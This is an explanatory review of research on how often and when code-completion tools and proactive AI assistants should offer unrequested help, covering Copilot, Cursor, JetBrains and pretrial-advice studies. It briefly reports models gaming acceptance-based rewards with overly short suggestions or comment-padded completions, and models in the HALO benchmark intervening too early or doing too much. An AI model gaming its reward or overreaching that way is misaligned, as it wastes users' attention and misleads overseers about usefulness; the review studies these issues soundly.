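| The example above | 20% |
| The suggestion finishes a word that takes one second to type and 0.9 seconds to check | 90% |
| The programmer waits three seconds for the suggestion instead of half a second | 37% |
| One accepted suggestion in 100 contains a bug that takes ten minutes to fix | 33% |
| A rejected suggestion still gives the programmer an idea that saves two seconds | 8% |

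The second row fits data from Mozannar and colleagues, in which the suggestions programmers were most likely to reject included completions of words they were already typing.

The last row breaks the derivation's assumption that a rejected suggestion doesn't affect how long the programmer then takes to write the code. A suggestion can name the right function but give it the wrong inputs, and a programmer who had forgotten the name will reject it but still benefit from seeing it. A wrong suggestion can also slow the programmer down by leading them in the wrong direction.

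In practice, nobody can calculate this threshold for each suggestion. When Mozannar and colleagues tried to predict how long a programmer would spend reading a suggestion, their best model explained only 13% of the variation. Editing and writing times are even harder to predict. They therefore predicted only the chance that a programmer would accept a suggestion, and hid suggestions whose chance fell below a fixed cutoff.

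### Testing the filter on past data

The data came from 535 Microsoft employees who used Copilot to write Python over two weeks. They accepted about a fifth of the 168,807 suggestions it showed them. The filter had two stages. The first used the code and the programmer's recent responses to rule out some suggestions before Copilot generated them. Otherwise, Copilot would generate the suggestion, and the second stage would decide whether to show it. Ruling out a suggestion early saves computing time, but the second stage is more accurate because it can use the suggestion itself.

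On held-out test data, the filter could hide 25.3% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. It could avoid generating 12.9% of suggestions altogether. A stricter setting that didn't try to save computation hid 52.9%, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%. Programmers rejected 77.5% of all suggestions in the test data, so a filter that hid suggestions at random would also have been right most of the time. The following table shows what each setting does to 1,000 suggestions.

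| | No filter | 25.3% hidden | 52.9% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 747 | 471 |
| Accepted | 225 | 212 | 179 |
| Hidden, though the programmer had accepted them | 0 | 13 | 46 |
| Acceptance rate | 22.5% | 28% | 38% |

The stricter setting looks best by acceptance rate, but it hides a fifth of the suggestions that programmers wanted. (Mozannar and colleagues put its acceptance rate at 45.6% and call this a likely overestimate. Their formula removes 4.6% of the accepted suggestions, when the lost ones are 4.6% of *all* suggestions.)

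On reading time alone, the milder setting might lose slightly more time than it saves. The suggestions it hides had a 5.3% chance of acceptance on average. By the threshold formula, hiding them saves time if each one would take the programmer more than 5.3% of the time that accepting one saves, or 0.8 seconds if accepting saves 15. In the eye-tracking study, developers looked at half of the suggestions for 0.9 seconds each, which averages 0.45 seconds across all suggestions. Whether the setting saves time overall depends on how long a programmer needs to refocus after a glance, which Alakmeh and colleagues describe as a micro-interruption. None of these studies measured that delay in seconds.

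Mozannar and colleagues tested their filter on old records, and they acknowledge that only a study with users could show whether it makes programmers more productive. Filters that do well on past data can do poorly in use. In *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion*, de Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024) gave 34 developers a completion plugin for two weeks, with one of four filters or none in each session. The filters blocked between 29% and 39% of requests, but even the best one barely improved the acceptance rate, from 1.42% without a filter to 1.44%. The other three lowered it. These results may not carry over to Copilot, because acceptance was very low throughout and the plugin used smaller models than commercial tools do.

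### What the programmer is doing

A filter can fail because the same suggestion may be welcome at one moment and a nuisance at another. Researchers distinguish between acceleration, when programmers know what they want to write and use the tool to write it faster, and exploration, when they are looking for an approach. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024), a review, reports that programmers find long suggestions the most distracting, and that complex suggestions disturb them most during acceleration and help more during exploration.

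A completion tool records keystrokes, but not whether a programmer is reading the suggestion, thinking about the design or looking something up on another screen. To find out how much this matters, Mozannar and colleagues used data from a separate study, *Reading between the lines* (2024), in which 21 programmers reviewed their own sessions and labeled what they had been doing at each point, choosing from 12 activities. The researchers then tried to predict whether the programmers had accepted each of 1,096 suggestions. Adding the labels raised the accuracy of the predictions from 61.9% to 83.6%.

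This is a large gain, but a real tool probably could not achieve all of it. The programmers labeled their activities after they knew whether they had accepted each suggestion, which may have influenced the labels. A tool would also have to guess the activity because it would not have these labels.

Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, built a filter that estimates how likely a programmer is to accept a suggestion. It uses only behavioral signals, such as typing speed, pauses and how often the programmer undoes something, and not the code itself. It blocks the request for a suggestion when the estimate is below 10%. After they introduced it at their research center, it blocked about 35% of requests, and acceptance rose from 18.4% to 34.2%.

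The filter cannot have caused all of that rise. Even if it had blocked only suggestions that nobody wanted, acceptance would have reached 18.4 ÷ 0.65, or about 28%. The study compared one period with another and had only nine active users, most of them new to this kind of tool, so they may have learned to use it better.

### Cursor's reward

Copilot's early filter worked in a similar way. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) that Parth Thakkar reverse-engineered Copilot in 2022 and found a small model that calculated a score from 11 facts about the situation, including the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Jackson et al. believe the score estimated the chance of acceptance, although GitHub had not said so.

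Jackson and colleagues work on Cursor's Tab feature, which predicts the programmer's next edit, including edits elsewhere in the code, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. They trained the model that writes the suggestions to decide when to make none, instead of adding a filter. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase the numerical reward its outputs receive.

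In their simplified version, the model earns 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the user rejects one, and gets 0 when it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75 × *p* − 0.25 × (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The reward for an accepted suggestion (Horvitz's *B*) is 0.75, and the penalty for a rejected one (his *C*) is 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore scores 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance scores −0.15. Showing nothing scores 0, so it is better whenever the chance is below 25%. Designers who want a different threshold, *t*, can set the reward to 1 − *t* and the penalty to *t*.

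Cursor trains the model in cycles. It releases a version whose choices are partly random, so that users respond to a variety of suggestions, and records what they accept and reject. The training algorithm then makes the choices that earned high rewards more likely and the others less likely. Because the updated model behaves differently, the old records are no longer a fair sample of how people respond to it, so Cursor has to release the new version and collect new records before the next training step. Each cycle takes an hour and a half to two hours.

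The reward matches a 25% threshold by construction, but 25% isn't necessarily the right threshold. If a glance takes 0.9 seconds and there is no wait, 25% is correct for suggestions that save 3.6 seconds, too low for those that save less, and too high for those that save more. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and accounts for a suggestion's size, which should help.

Cursor reports that the new model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and has a 28% higher acceptance rate, both in relative terms. If the old model had shown 1,000 suggestions and users had accepted 250, the new one would show 790 and users would accept about 253. They would accept about as many suggestions as before and reject about 213 fewer, which would reduce annoyance. But the company's figures don't show whether the accepted code was correct, how much of it programmers kept, whether they finished their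 work sooner, or whether they read the suggestions before pressing Tab.

### Short suggestions and long comments

A model rewarded for accepted suggestions can do well by making suggestions that are easy to accept. Suppose each line of a three-line suggestion independently has an 80% chance of being right, so the whole suggestion has a 51% chance (0.8³). A tool that offers the same code one line at a time will have an acceptance rate of about 80%, even though the programmer has to stop three times instead of once.

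Mozannar and colleagues tested this with 164 programming problems. They cut each correct solution off at every point and used a model trained on Copilot's records to pick the piece programmers would be most likely to accept. The ideal choice was the full solution. But when the model was also given the first few lines of the solution, it picked a piece that ended within the first fifth of the remaining code in more than 60 problems, and in at least 40 it picked the very first fragment, often less than a word. The model was trained only on suggestions Copilot had shown, many of which may have been short, which could partly explain why it favored short pieces.

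GitHub explains in *The road to better completions* that it originally optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the characters that programmers accept and then keep. By its own figures, a newer model raised that count by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

Under the new measures, an early version of the retrained model produced completions that were too long and full of comments (notes that don't affect how the code runs), and GitHub had to add a penalty for unnecessary comments. A reward for usefulness can favor suggestions that are too long if it ignores the time spent reading them, whereas rewarding acceptance alone favors suggestions that are too short.

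Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, put the reader's time into the reward directly, for a tool that completes ordinary text. An accepted suggestion earns one point per letter. Every suggestion, accepted or not, costs 0.077 points per letter for reading and another 0.115 points for moving the eyes. Working through the sum gives a threshold that depends on length:

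*p* > 0.077 + 0.115 ÷ number of letters

This comes to 19% for one letter and 10% for five. Splitting a suggestion into pieces no longer helps as much, because the reader has to look up for each piece. However, when Chitnis and colleagues measured nine people, a glance delayed them by only about 10 milliseconds if the suggestion matched what they were typing and 50 if it didn't, regardless of the suggestion's length. With delays that short, a tool that aims only at typing speed should show nearly every suggestion. They concluded that speed was the wrong goal and that satisfaction and convenience deserved more attention.

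All of these thresholds treat each suggestion as a separate decision and don't account for how earlier suggestions might affect acceptance of later ones. In the clinics that Ancker and colleagues studied, clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them. Chitnis and colleagues looked for a similar effect and found no evidence of it, but a short test with nine people could easily miss fatigue that takes months to develop.

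### Accepting without checking

A high acceptance rate can also mean that programmers have stopped reading the suggestions. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, tested this with Clover, a completion tool they built for a first-year programming course at Temple University. Clover suggested one line at a time and was designed to suggest a wrong one occasionally. For example, a student who needed to add one to a counter might see code that subtracted one. Nobody had told the students about these attention checks, which they failed if they accepted the wrong line.

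Among the 55 students in the analysis, those who pressed Tab more often failed many more checks. The rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean that the students ranked in the same order on both measures. Part of this correlation is automatic, because failing a check means accepting a suggestion. A student who accepted nothing would pass every check, even without reading the suggestions.

A better measure of attention would compare how often each student accepted good and bad suggestions. One student might accept 60% of both, while another accepts 65% of the good ones and 10% of the bad. If one suggestion in ten is bad, their overall acceptance rates are 60% and 59.5%, but only the second student is checking. In Lee and See's terms, that student's trust has much higher resolution. A company that looks only at acceptance rates can't tell the two students apart, and a reward based on acceptance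 counts the bad suggestions the first student accepts as successes.

The study does not show that inattention harmed the students' work. Students who failed more checks passed slightly fewer of the tests on their final program, but the correlation was only −0.17. They had an hour for one exercise and could run the program to catch errors they had let through. Students who took longer to respond to suggestions failed somewhat fewer checks (−0.26), but the paper contradicts itself on whether they also did better on the exercise.

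Experienced programmers may also read suggested code less carefully than they would read a colleague's. *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (2022) used eye tracking to compare programmers working with Copilot and with a human partner, and found that they spent 12% to 16% less time looking at Copilot's code. Tools now suggest much larger changes than they did then. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) warns that suggestions spanning several lines or files take more effort to verify, so programmers may be less likely to inspect them properly.

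Over-trust in ordinary code completion mostly means accepting suggestions too readily. Hardly anyone takes the absence of a suggestion as a sign that their code is correct, so reliance on silence, which was a problem with the sepsis and colonoscopy systems, is rare here. This may be changing with next edit suggestions, which lead the programmer from one necessary change to the next. When the suggestions stop, a programmer who has renamed something and pressed Tab through the places that need updating may well assume that none are left.

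### How completion tools set the rate now

Current tools use several of these methods together. GitHub reports that developers complained in 2025 that Copilot was showing too many next edit suggestions. The company added more training examples in which the correct response was to suggest nothing, and adjusted the thresholds for showing a suggestion. It tests each new model on a small share of real requests before release. The table compares each release with the one before it. The last column is the product of the other two, assuming that the number of occasions for a suggestion stayed the same.

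| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |
| Cursor, 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |

The April release was the only one in which programmers clearly accepted more suggestions, although it had the smallest rise in acceptance rate. The later releases mainly removed suggestions that people would have rejected. That is useful, but a 26.5% rise in the acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean that programmers accepted more suggestions. In November they probably accepted slightly fewer than before. The suggestions they accepted may have been better or longer, but these figures don't measure that.

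JetBrains uses one model to decide whether to generate a suggestion and another to decide whether to show it. In *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) tested the second model on programmers working in three languages. The acceptance rate rose by between 33% and 48%, depending on the language, while the share of code that came from completions fell by between 10% and 14%. The fall was not statistically significant in any language, but the groups had only 62 to 151 people each, and the share fell in all three languages. If the fall is real, the filter raised the acceptance rate but reduced how much code the tool contributed.

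The test of the first model with about 3,500 programmers found much smaller effects, including a 2.7% rise in acceptance. The model blocked about 20% of the requests that reached it, but the number of suggestions generated per person fell by only 13.8%. This is probably because a programmer who gets no suggestion keeps typing, which soon gives the tool another chance to make one. A test on past records doesn't account for this, because it counts every blocked suggestion as permanently lost.

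GitHub found that some developers wanted fewer next edit suggestions while others wanted them immediately and all the time, so no single rate suits everyone. It has added settings, much like Horvitz's slider, and is exploring a version that becomes more active or more restrained depending on whether the developer accepts, dismisses or ignores its suggestions. This could spare many people a lot of annoyance. But if the tool learns only from acceptance, it will make the most suggestions to people who accept nearly everything, and Clover's results suggest that some of them don't read what they accept.

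## Assistants that speak up unasked: experiments on rate and timing

Unlike most code completion tools, newer assistants can comment on parts of the work that the programmer is not looking at, such as a bug in a function finished an hour ago. This kind of comment may be more useful than a suggestion for the next line of code, but the programmer has to turn away from the current task to judge it. Recent experiments have varied how often these assistants make suggestions, and when.

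### Every 5 seconds or every 20

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Need Help?*, tested a chat assistant that sits beside a code editor and makes suggestions without being asked. Each suggestion appears as a one-sentence summary, which the programmer can open, copy or delete. The assistant shows nothing while the programmer is typing. After a five-second pause, it can show three suggestions if at least 20 seconds have passed since the last ones. It also makes suggestions immediately when the programmer runs code that produces an error.

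In the experiment, 65 students each programmed for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant, which only answered questions, and for 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions. The standard version worked as described above. The second could also preview its changes in the student's code. The third, the frequent version, waited 5 seconds instead of 20 and showed five suggestions instead of three, which raised the maximum for a student who had stopped typing from nine suggestions a minute to 60.

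| | Standard | With preview | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wait between suggestions | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Suggestions at a time | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Students who preferred it to ordinary chat | 90% | 80% | 47% |
| Increase in test cases passed, compared with ordinary chat | 18% | 12.1% | 11.6% |

Students called the frequent version "distracting" and "annoying", yet they got more done with it than with ordinary chat. It is less clear whether the higher rate made the assistant less useful, because the margins of error on 18% and 11.6% overlap, and the version with previews, which had the lower rate, did about as well as the frequent one. The evidence on preference is much stronger, since both slower versions were significantly more popular than the frequent one.

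The students could not turn the assistant off, but in ordinary work a programmer who finds it annoying can, so a preference like this could affect productivity. If everyone who did not prefer the proactive assistant stopped using it, and everyone else gained the average amount, the average gain would fall from 18% to about 16% for the standard version and from 11.6% to about 5.5% for the frequent one. Much of the harm from a high suggestion rate could therefore come from people abandoning the assistant, which a 20-minute experiment cannot measure.

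Students opened more suggestions per task in the frequent version than in the standard version (9.5 compared with 6.4) but copied fewer (2.1 compared with 3.1). Neither difference was statistically significant. Students copied about a fifth of the suggestions they opened in the frequent version and about half in the standard version, which may mean that the frequent version wasted their attention. However, the paper's figures appear inconsistent, because a later passage seems to give 0.8 copies per task for the standard version. If that figure is correct, students copied more from the frequent version.

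Two features of the design make the results harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues removed some guiding prompts from the frequent version, so its suggestions may have been worse as well as more numerous. The ordinary chat assistant also could not see the student's code, which led one student to call it "pretty useless". Some of the gain from the proactive versions may therefore have come from their access to the code, and an assistant that could see the code but waited for questions might have done as well.

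### Waiting for a break in the work

Chen's assistant could make a suggestion when the programmer paused for five seconds, but a pause can mean that the programmer is thinking hard. An assistant can instead wait for a task boundary, a point between finishing one piece of work and starting the next. The idea comes from earlier research on interruptions, which found that mental workload falls at these points.

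Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, tested unrequested offers of help in the daily work of professional developers. They added a feature to JetBrains's code editor Fleet that offered to improve the developer's code. Fifteen developers completed the five-day study, and the software recorded 229 offers on 18 computers. Each offer was a small notice that the developer could open, dismiss or ignore.

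Most of the offers (155) came after a commit, when a developer saves finished changes to the project's history. Developers opened 52% of these. Another 35 came when a developer gave the AI an unclear instruction, and developers opened 46% of them. The remaining 39 came just after a developer had rejected an edit by the AI. Developers opened 31% of these offers and dismissed 62%, and one developer said these offers felt "like advertisement".

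Kuo and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference to timing, but the offers also differed in content. After a commit, the assistant offered to review finished work. After a rejected edit, it offered more help to someone who had just turned its help down, an offer that might be unwelcome at any time. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to make the same offer at different times. The study also covered only 18 computers, so a few developers' habits could account for much of the difference.

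The study also found that, among suggestions developers accepted or copied, they took an average of 45 seconds to respond to those the assistant had initiated and 101 seconds to respond to those they had requested. The shorter time may reflect easier material more than better timing, because most proactive suggestions were ready-made changes, and only 15% were example code that the developer had to adapt, compared with 42% of requested suggestions. Developers opened about 109 of the 229 offers, but the comparison includes only 33 proactive suggestions, so many of the opened offers may have led to nothing they used.

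### Breaks that come too often

Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, compared more kinds of moment. Eighteen computer science students each completed three programming tasks with three versions of an assistant called Codellaborator. One version responded only to requests. Another could send messages and edit the code on its own initiative. The third could do the same, but it also showed where it was working with a visible cursor and let students hold conversations attached to particular lines. (A later paper describes this study as interviews with 24 developers, which is wrong.)

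The assistant intervened unasked 398 times. Students made use of 53% of these interventions and ignored or did not notice 35%. The other 12% were disruptions, in which a student stopped to look, found the intervention unhelpful, and dismissed or reversed it. Students responded best after they had pasted in several lines of code (73%), written a comment (69%) or run the program (67%).

Finishing a block of code, such as a loop, is also a task boundary, but students ignored about half of the 107 interventions made at that point. Many of these messages only acknowledged the finished code and asked whether the student needed more help. Programmers often finish small blocks, so an assistant that responds to each one will interrupt them frequently, even if it never does so mid-block.

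Long pauses did not work well as a cue for offering help either. The assistant offered help after 30 seconds without activity, and waited longer the next time if the student ignored it. But students said they were usually thinking during these pauses, and preferred to ask for help once they had failed to solve the problem themselves.

Help offered after a student wrote a comment was among the most often used, but it also caused many disruptions because some students wrote comments as notes to themselves and did not expect a reply. An average rate of use can hide these disruptions, since the same message may please one programmer and interrupt another.

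Students rated disruption on a seven-point scale, giving 1.6 to the version that responded only to requests, 4.6 to the proactive version without the visible cursor and 3.8 to the proactive version with it. The difference between the two proactive versions was not statistically significant. Both cut the average time students took to interpret each of the assistant's actions, from 34.5 seconds to about 19. This resembles the JetBrains result, but some of the messages were simple acknowledgments, which take little time to read. Students did not finish their tasks significantly faster.

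Pu and colleagues conclude that disruptions were most common while students were writing code, which accounted for 18 disruptions, or 33% of the total. Writing code also accounted for 38% of all interactions, so each interaction was slightly less likely than average to be disruptive. Interactions during debugging were much less likely to be disruptive, making up 26% of all interactions but only 7% of disruptions. Someone whose program has just failed has an obvious reason to want help, and the error message gives the assistant something specific to respond to.

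### Timing help by the user's body

An assistant could also try to detect when a person is struggling. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026), 32 people answered multiple-choice questions on general knowledge while sensors on two fingers measured skin conductance, which rises with stress and mental effort. The software combined these readings with hesitant mouse movements and the known difficulty of the question to estimate mental load, and offered help when the estimate passed a threshold. People who accepted could select any part of the question for a language model to explain.

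The system adjusted its threshold for offering help after every question. If it had offered no help and the person answered incorrectly, it lowered the threshold by four steps, which made it more likely to offer help. If the person declined help and answered correctly, it raised the threshold by four steps. Other outcomes changed the threshold by one or two steps. Each participant also answered questions with this rule reversed and with random changes to the threshold.

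| | Normal rule | Random changes | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers of help per 20 questions | 14.0 | 11.2 | 11.5 |
| Share of offers accepted | 68% | 44% | 39% |
| Questions answered correctly | 62% | 55% | 51% |

The number of offers did not differ significantly, but people accepted many more of them under the normal rule and answered more questions correctly. Liu and colleagues report that the normal rule improved accuracy by 21% over a calibration block at the start of the session, in which people answered 41% of questions correctly. Compared with random changes, which is a fairer comparison, the gain was seven percentage points, or between one and two questions in 20.

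Better timing within each person's session may not fully explain the result. The number of offers varied much more between people under the other two rules, which suggests that some people received help on nearly every question and others on very few. The normal rule may have worked partly by avoiding these extremes. The rule also depended on knowing whether each answer was correct. An assistant for programmers or doctors would rarely have this information, and if it did, it could often just point out the mistake.

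In interviews, 30 of the 32 participants said that the help did not interrupt them. Some complained that they had come to expect help, and that when none appeared they waited for it and became frustrated. Within an hour, a frequent and useful assistant had changed how some people approached questions they might have tried to answer alone.

### A comment after every move

*Oops, Not Now* (Li, Maram and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for Parallel, a puzzle game that teaches programming by having players place signals and link them together. Every time a player created a link, the assistant sent a message about it, with no minimum wait between messages. Players could turn these messages off.

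Ten people with a background in computer science played one level with this assistant and another with a display of other players' solutions. Most preferred the display, and at least five minimized the assistant or stopped using it. Four named its interruptions as a drawback. One objected that it gave feedback after every change, "even though you haven't finished your updates". A solution might take several links, so the feedback often came before the player had finished. Another player received a message about an element they had already removed.

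Several players who disliked the interruptions found the assistant's explanations useful when they asked for them, while others found its advice generic or repetitive. This suggests that the rate and timing of the messages were at fault as well as their content. Li and colleagues did not test a version that spoke less often, so their study cannot show whether a message after every fifth link, or only after a failed attempt, would have kept more players interested. *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), a survey of students, found that those who expected unrequested help to be annoying were less willing to accept it, while those who thought it could adapt to them were more willing.

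### Does good timing permit a higher rate?

The suggestion rates in these studies differ greatly. The next table converts them to comparable terms where possible. The JetBrains range is wide because some developers dropped out during the week, and the Codellaborator figure assumes that all interventions came from the two proactive versions.

| Assistant | Unrequested offers | Response |
|---|---|---|
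| JetBrains | About 3 to 6 a day per computer | Developers opened 48% |
| Codellaborator | One every 90 seconds | Students used 53% |
| Survey help, normal rule | One every 75 seconds | Participants accepted 68% |
| Chen's standard version | Up to 3 every 20 seconds | 90% preferred it to ordinary chat |
| Chen's frequent version | Up to 5 every 5 seconds | 47% preferred it to ordinary chat |
| Game assistant | One for every new link | At least 5 of 10 players minimized or abandoned it |

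Students used about the same share of Codellaborator's interventions as professionals opened in the JetBrains study, although the students received far more of them. This is only weak evidence that people tolerate a high rate if the timing is good, because the two percentages are not really comparable. Students doing a set task in a laboratory expect to deal with the software being tested, while professionals have other work to finish.

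The survey experiment is better evidence, because the version with the best timing made at least as many offers as the others and people still accepted a larger share. The participants needed a lot of help. They answered only 41% of the calibration questions correctly, which would leave about 12 wrong answers in a block of 20, so 14 offers is not excessive. An experienced programmer who needs help twice an hour would probably find one offer every 75 seconds unbearable, even if each came during a pause.

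None of these experiments varied rate and timing independently. Chen and colleagues changed the rate, along with the prompts, and Liu and colleagues changed the timing while the rate stayed roughly the same. Testing directly whether good timing permits a higher rate would need four groups, given few or many suggestions, either at task boundaries or at random times. If it does, extra suggestions should do less harm at task boundaries than at random times.

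Good moments to offer advice are limited. A developer who commits code four times a day gives an assistant four chances to offer a review after a commit. An assistant that makes 20 offers a day has to make the other 16 at other moments, which will probably be worse. Waiting for a commit therefore improves the timing and also lowers the rate, which may partly explain why developers liked it. Smaller boundaries, such as the end of each block of code, allow more offers, but Codellaborator's results suggest that people then start to ignore them. The evidence for making fewer, better-timed suggestions is stronger than the evidence for raising the rate once the timing is good.

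### How current models choose when to act

Fixed rules like "wait for a commit" may matter less if a language model can judge whether to intervene. In *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models on 400 invented situations involving email, calendars, payments and other everyday tasks. Each time, the model looked through the available information and then did nothing, alerted the user, prepared something or took action. Twenty human judges decided whether 8,000 of these responses were acceptable.

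The judges rejected 3,575 responses, and in 61% of those the model had intervened too early or done too much. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did nothing in 30% of cases, and judges accepted 73% of its responses overall. Doing nothing more often did not always help. The small model Qwen3.5-9B did nothing in 21% of cases, but judges accepted only 42% of its responses, mainly because they rejected about 62% of its interventions. They also thought it should have helped in almost half of the cases where it did nothing.

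Among the stronger models, Claude Opus 5.5 did nothing in 32% of cases and Grok 4.7 did nothing in only 4%. Judges accepted about 65% of each model's interventions. Per 100 cases, Opus therefore made about 18 fewer acceptable interventions than Grok, but also about 10 fewer that judges rejected. Opus has the higher overall score (70% compared with 65%) because the judges also gave credit for correctly doing nothing. A user who is only slightly bothered by unwanted help might still prefer Grok.

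The judges did not use these assistants day to day, and each response started from a fresh situation. An intervention that is acceptable on its own may be annoying after ten others the same day. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026), a position paper, proposes similar standards for coding assistants, including whether they stay silent when they have nothing worthwhile to add.

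### Longer use

Apart from the JetBrains study, the user experiments above lasted between 40 and about 90 minutes. That is long enough to irritate people, but too short for them to develop the habits seen in hospitals. At the Seoul hospital described earlier, doctors' override rate began to rise only after a year.

Kuo and colleagues found that developers' responses stayed stable over the five days, and took this as a sign that developers had not tired of the assistant. But the number of computers in active use fell from 18 to eight. If the developers who disliked the offers left first, the response rate among the rest could stay the same even as the assistant lost users. Some may also have left for unrelated reasons, such as a busy week.

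An assistant that adapts to each person might hold people's interest for longer. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one on simulated users, then let it adjust to the preferences of 34 real people, who reported more satisfaction and trust over several sessions. However, the participants were responding to scenarios, so a badly timed message did not interrupt anything they needed to do.

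*Interacting with Alexa* (2026), a much longer study, followed one person with Down syndrome who used Amazon's voice assistant for nine months. Alexa gave 1,350 unrequested prompts to act, about five a day, for tasks such as household chores and taking medication. The person completed the task after 95% of them, including all 270 medication reminders, but this is only one person, who might have done many of the tasks anyway. The rate may be high because the prompts, unlike most of the suggestions above, concerned tasks that were part of the person's routine, and many came at the same time each day, so they required little judgment and caused little surprise. Such dependable reminders could become a risk, because someone who relies on them may stop keeping track of their medication and would then be likely to miss a dose when a reminder fails.

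## Giving advice only when it is likely to help

Most of the assistants in the last section timed their help by looking for pauses, finished work or signs of strain. An assistant could instead ask for the person's own answer first and give advice only if the advice is likely to be better. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) tested this idea on pretrial release decisions in the United States. A judge has to estimate how likely a defendant is, if released, to miss a court date or commit another crime. Judges often receive an algorithm's estimate of this risk as well, and it is usually provided in every case.

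Noti and Chen had reason to doubt that people need advice in every case. They looked at an earlier experiment in which people made a prediction, saw the algorithm's estimate and could then revise their prediction. The first prediction was more accurate than the algorithm's in 36% of cases. Seeing the estimate made people's predictions worse in 32% of those cases, or about one in nine of all cases.

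### Training the policy

Their system has two parts. A risk algorithm estimates the chance that a defendant will break the terms, and a second model, the advising policy, decides whether to show that estimate. To train the policy, the researchers used 6,250 predictions that 250 people had made without advice. Courts had released all the defendants, so the outcomes were known. The researchers labeled a prediction "advise" if the algorithm's estimate was closer to the outcome than the person's was, and "do not advise" otherwise. They labeled about a third of the predictions "advise".

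Noti and Chen enlarged this data to 81,058 examples by adding copies of each defendant with slightly different ages and by simulating more predictions. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict the label from the defendant's description, the algorithm's estimate and the person's own prediction. The policy shows the estimate when the forest's score is above 0.42. This display threshold is like those for code suggestions, but they chose it so that the policy would give advice in a third of the training cases, without weighing the downside of interrupting people.

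In the experiment, 1,096 people recruited online each judged 50 defendants from short descriptions and entered a risk between 0% and 100%, in steps of 10. More accurate predictions earned them more money. One group never saw the algorithm's estimate, and another always saw it after entering a prediction. The learned policy determined when a third group saw it. A fourth group had a 30% chance of seeing each estimate, unless it matched the person's own prediction. For the last group, an "omniscient" policy used the real outcomes to show the estimate exactly when it was more accurate than the person's prediction. Nobody could build such a policy, but it shows the potential gain from better selection.

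| | No advice | Random | Learned | Omniscient | Always shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions that received advice | 0% | 25% | 37% | 39% | 100% |
| Share of advice that was more accurate than the person | – | 52% | 65% | 100% | 42% |
| Acceptance rate | – | 68.3% | 73.5% | 72.3% | 30.5% |
| Quadratic score | 0.719 | 0.755 | 0.781 | 0.825 | 0.770 |
| False-positive rate | 52.6% | 39.4% | 22.9% | 19.6% | 38.0% |
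| False-negative rate | 36.3% | 43.6% | 51.4% | 37.5% | 41.8% |

The quadratic score is 1 minus the squared error. Someone who estimates a 30% risk that a defendant will break the terms scores 0.91 if the defendant keeps to them (1 − 0.3²) and 0.51 if not (1 − 0.7²). By this measure, the learned policy beat always giving advice by a small but statistically significant margin, although people saw the estimate in little more than a third of cases.

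A participant could have matched the score of the group with the learned policy without reading the descriptions. About a third of the defendants broke their terms, so entering 30% every time would have scored about 0.78. The algorithm itself scored only 0.80. Noti and Chen also report that people with the learned policy outperformed the algorithm on a second score, 1 minus the absolute error. But entering 0% for everyone would have scored about 0.67, more than any group achieved, so this second score is a poor measure of how well people predict risk.

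### Rate or selection

People accepted the learned policy's advice more than twice as often as constant advice. This could be because the advice was rarer or because the policy chose well when to give it. The random group also received advice rarely, but at times that were not selected. It accepted 68.3% of the advice, nearly as much as the learned group, yet its predictions were less accurate than those of people who always saw the estimate. Making advice rarer may therefore have made people more willing to accept it, but it did not make their predictions more accurate.

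Noti and Chen counted advice as accepted only if the person first entered a different number and then switched to exactly the algorithm's number. This happened in about 17% of all predictions in the random group (68.3% of 25%), about 27% in the learned group, and at most 30.5% in the group with constant advice. The last figure is an upper limit because the acceptance rate leaves out first predictions that already matched the algorithm's. Although constant advice had a low acceptance rate, people may have adopted it about as often as the learned policy's advice. If so, the learned policy probably did better because a larger share of its advice was worth following.

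The gap between constant and random advice is similar under a second measure that counts partial moves toward the advice. On average, people moved 32% of the way toward constant advice and 77% of the way toward random advice. A strict definition alone could have understated the influence of constant advice, because someone who moved from 20% to 30% after seeing an estimate of 40% would count as rejecting it.

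The screens also differed: the random, learned and omniscient policies required people to accept the advice or edit their prediction, while people given constant advice saw the estimate and could leave their prediction as it was. This could account for much of the difference in acceptance. The learned policy's message also described the person's prediction as "likely to have high error", while the random policy's message gave only the estimate. Because of this, and because the random group received less advice, even the comparison between those two groups does not isolate the effect of choosing when to give advice.

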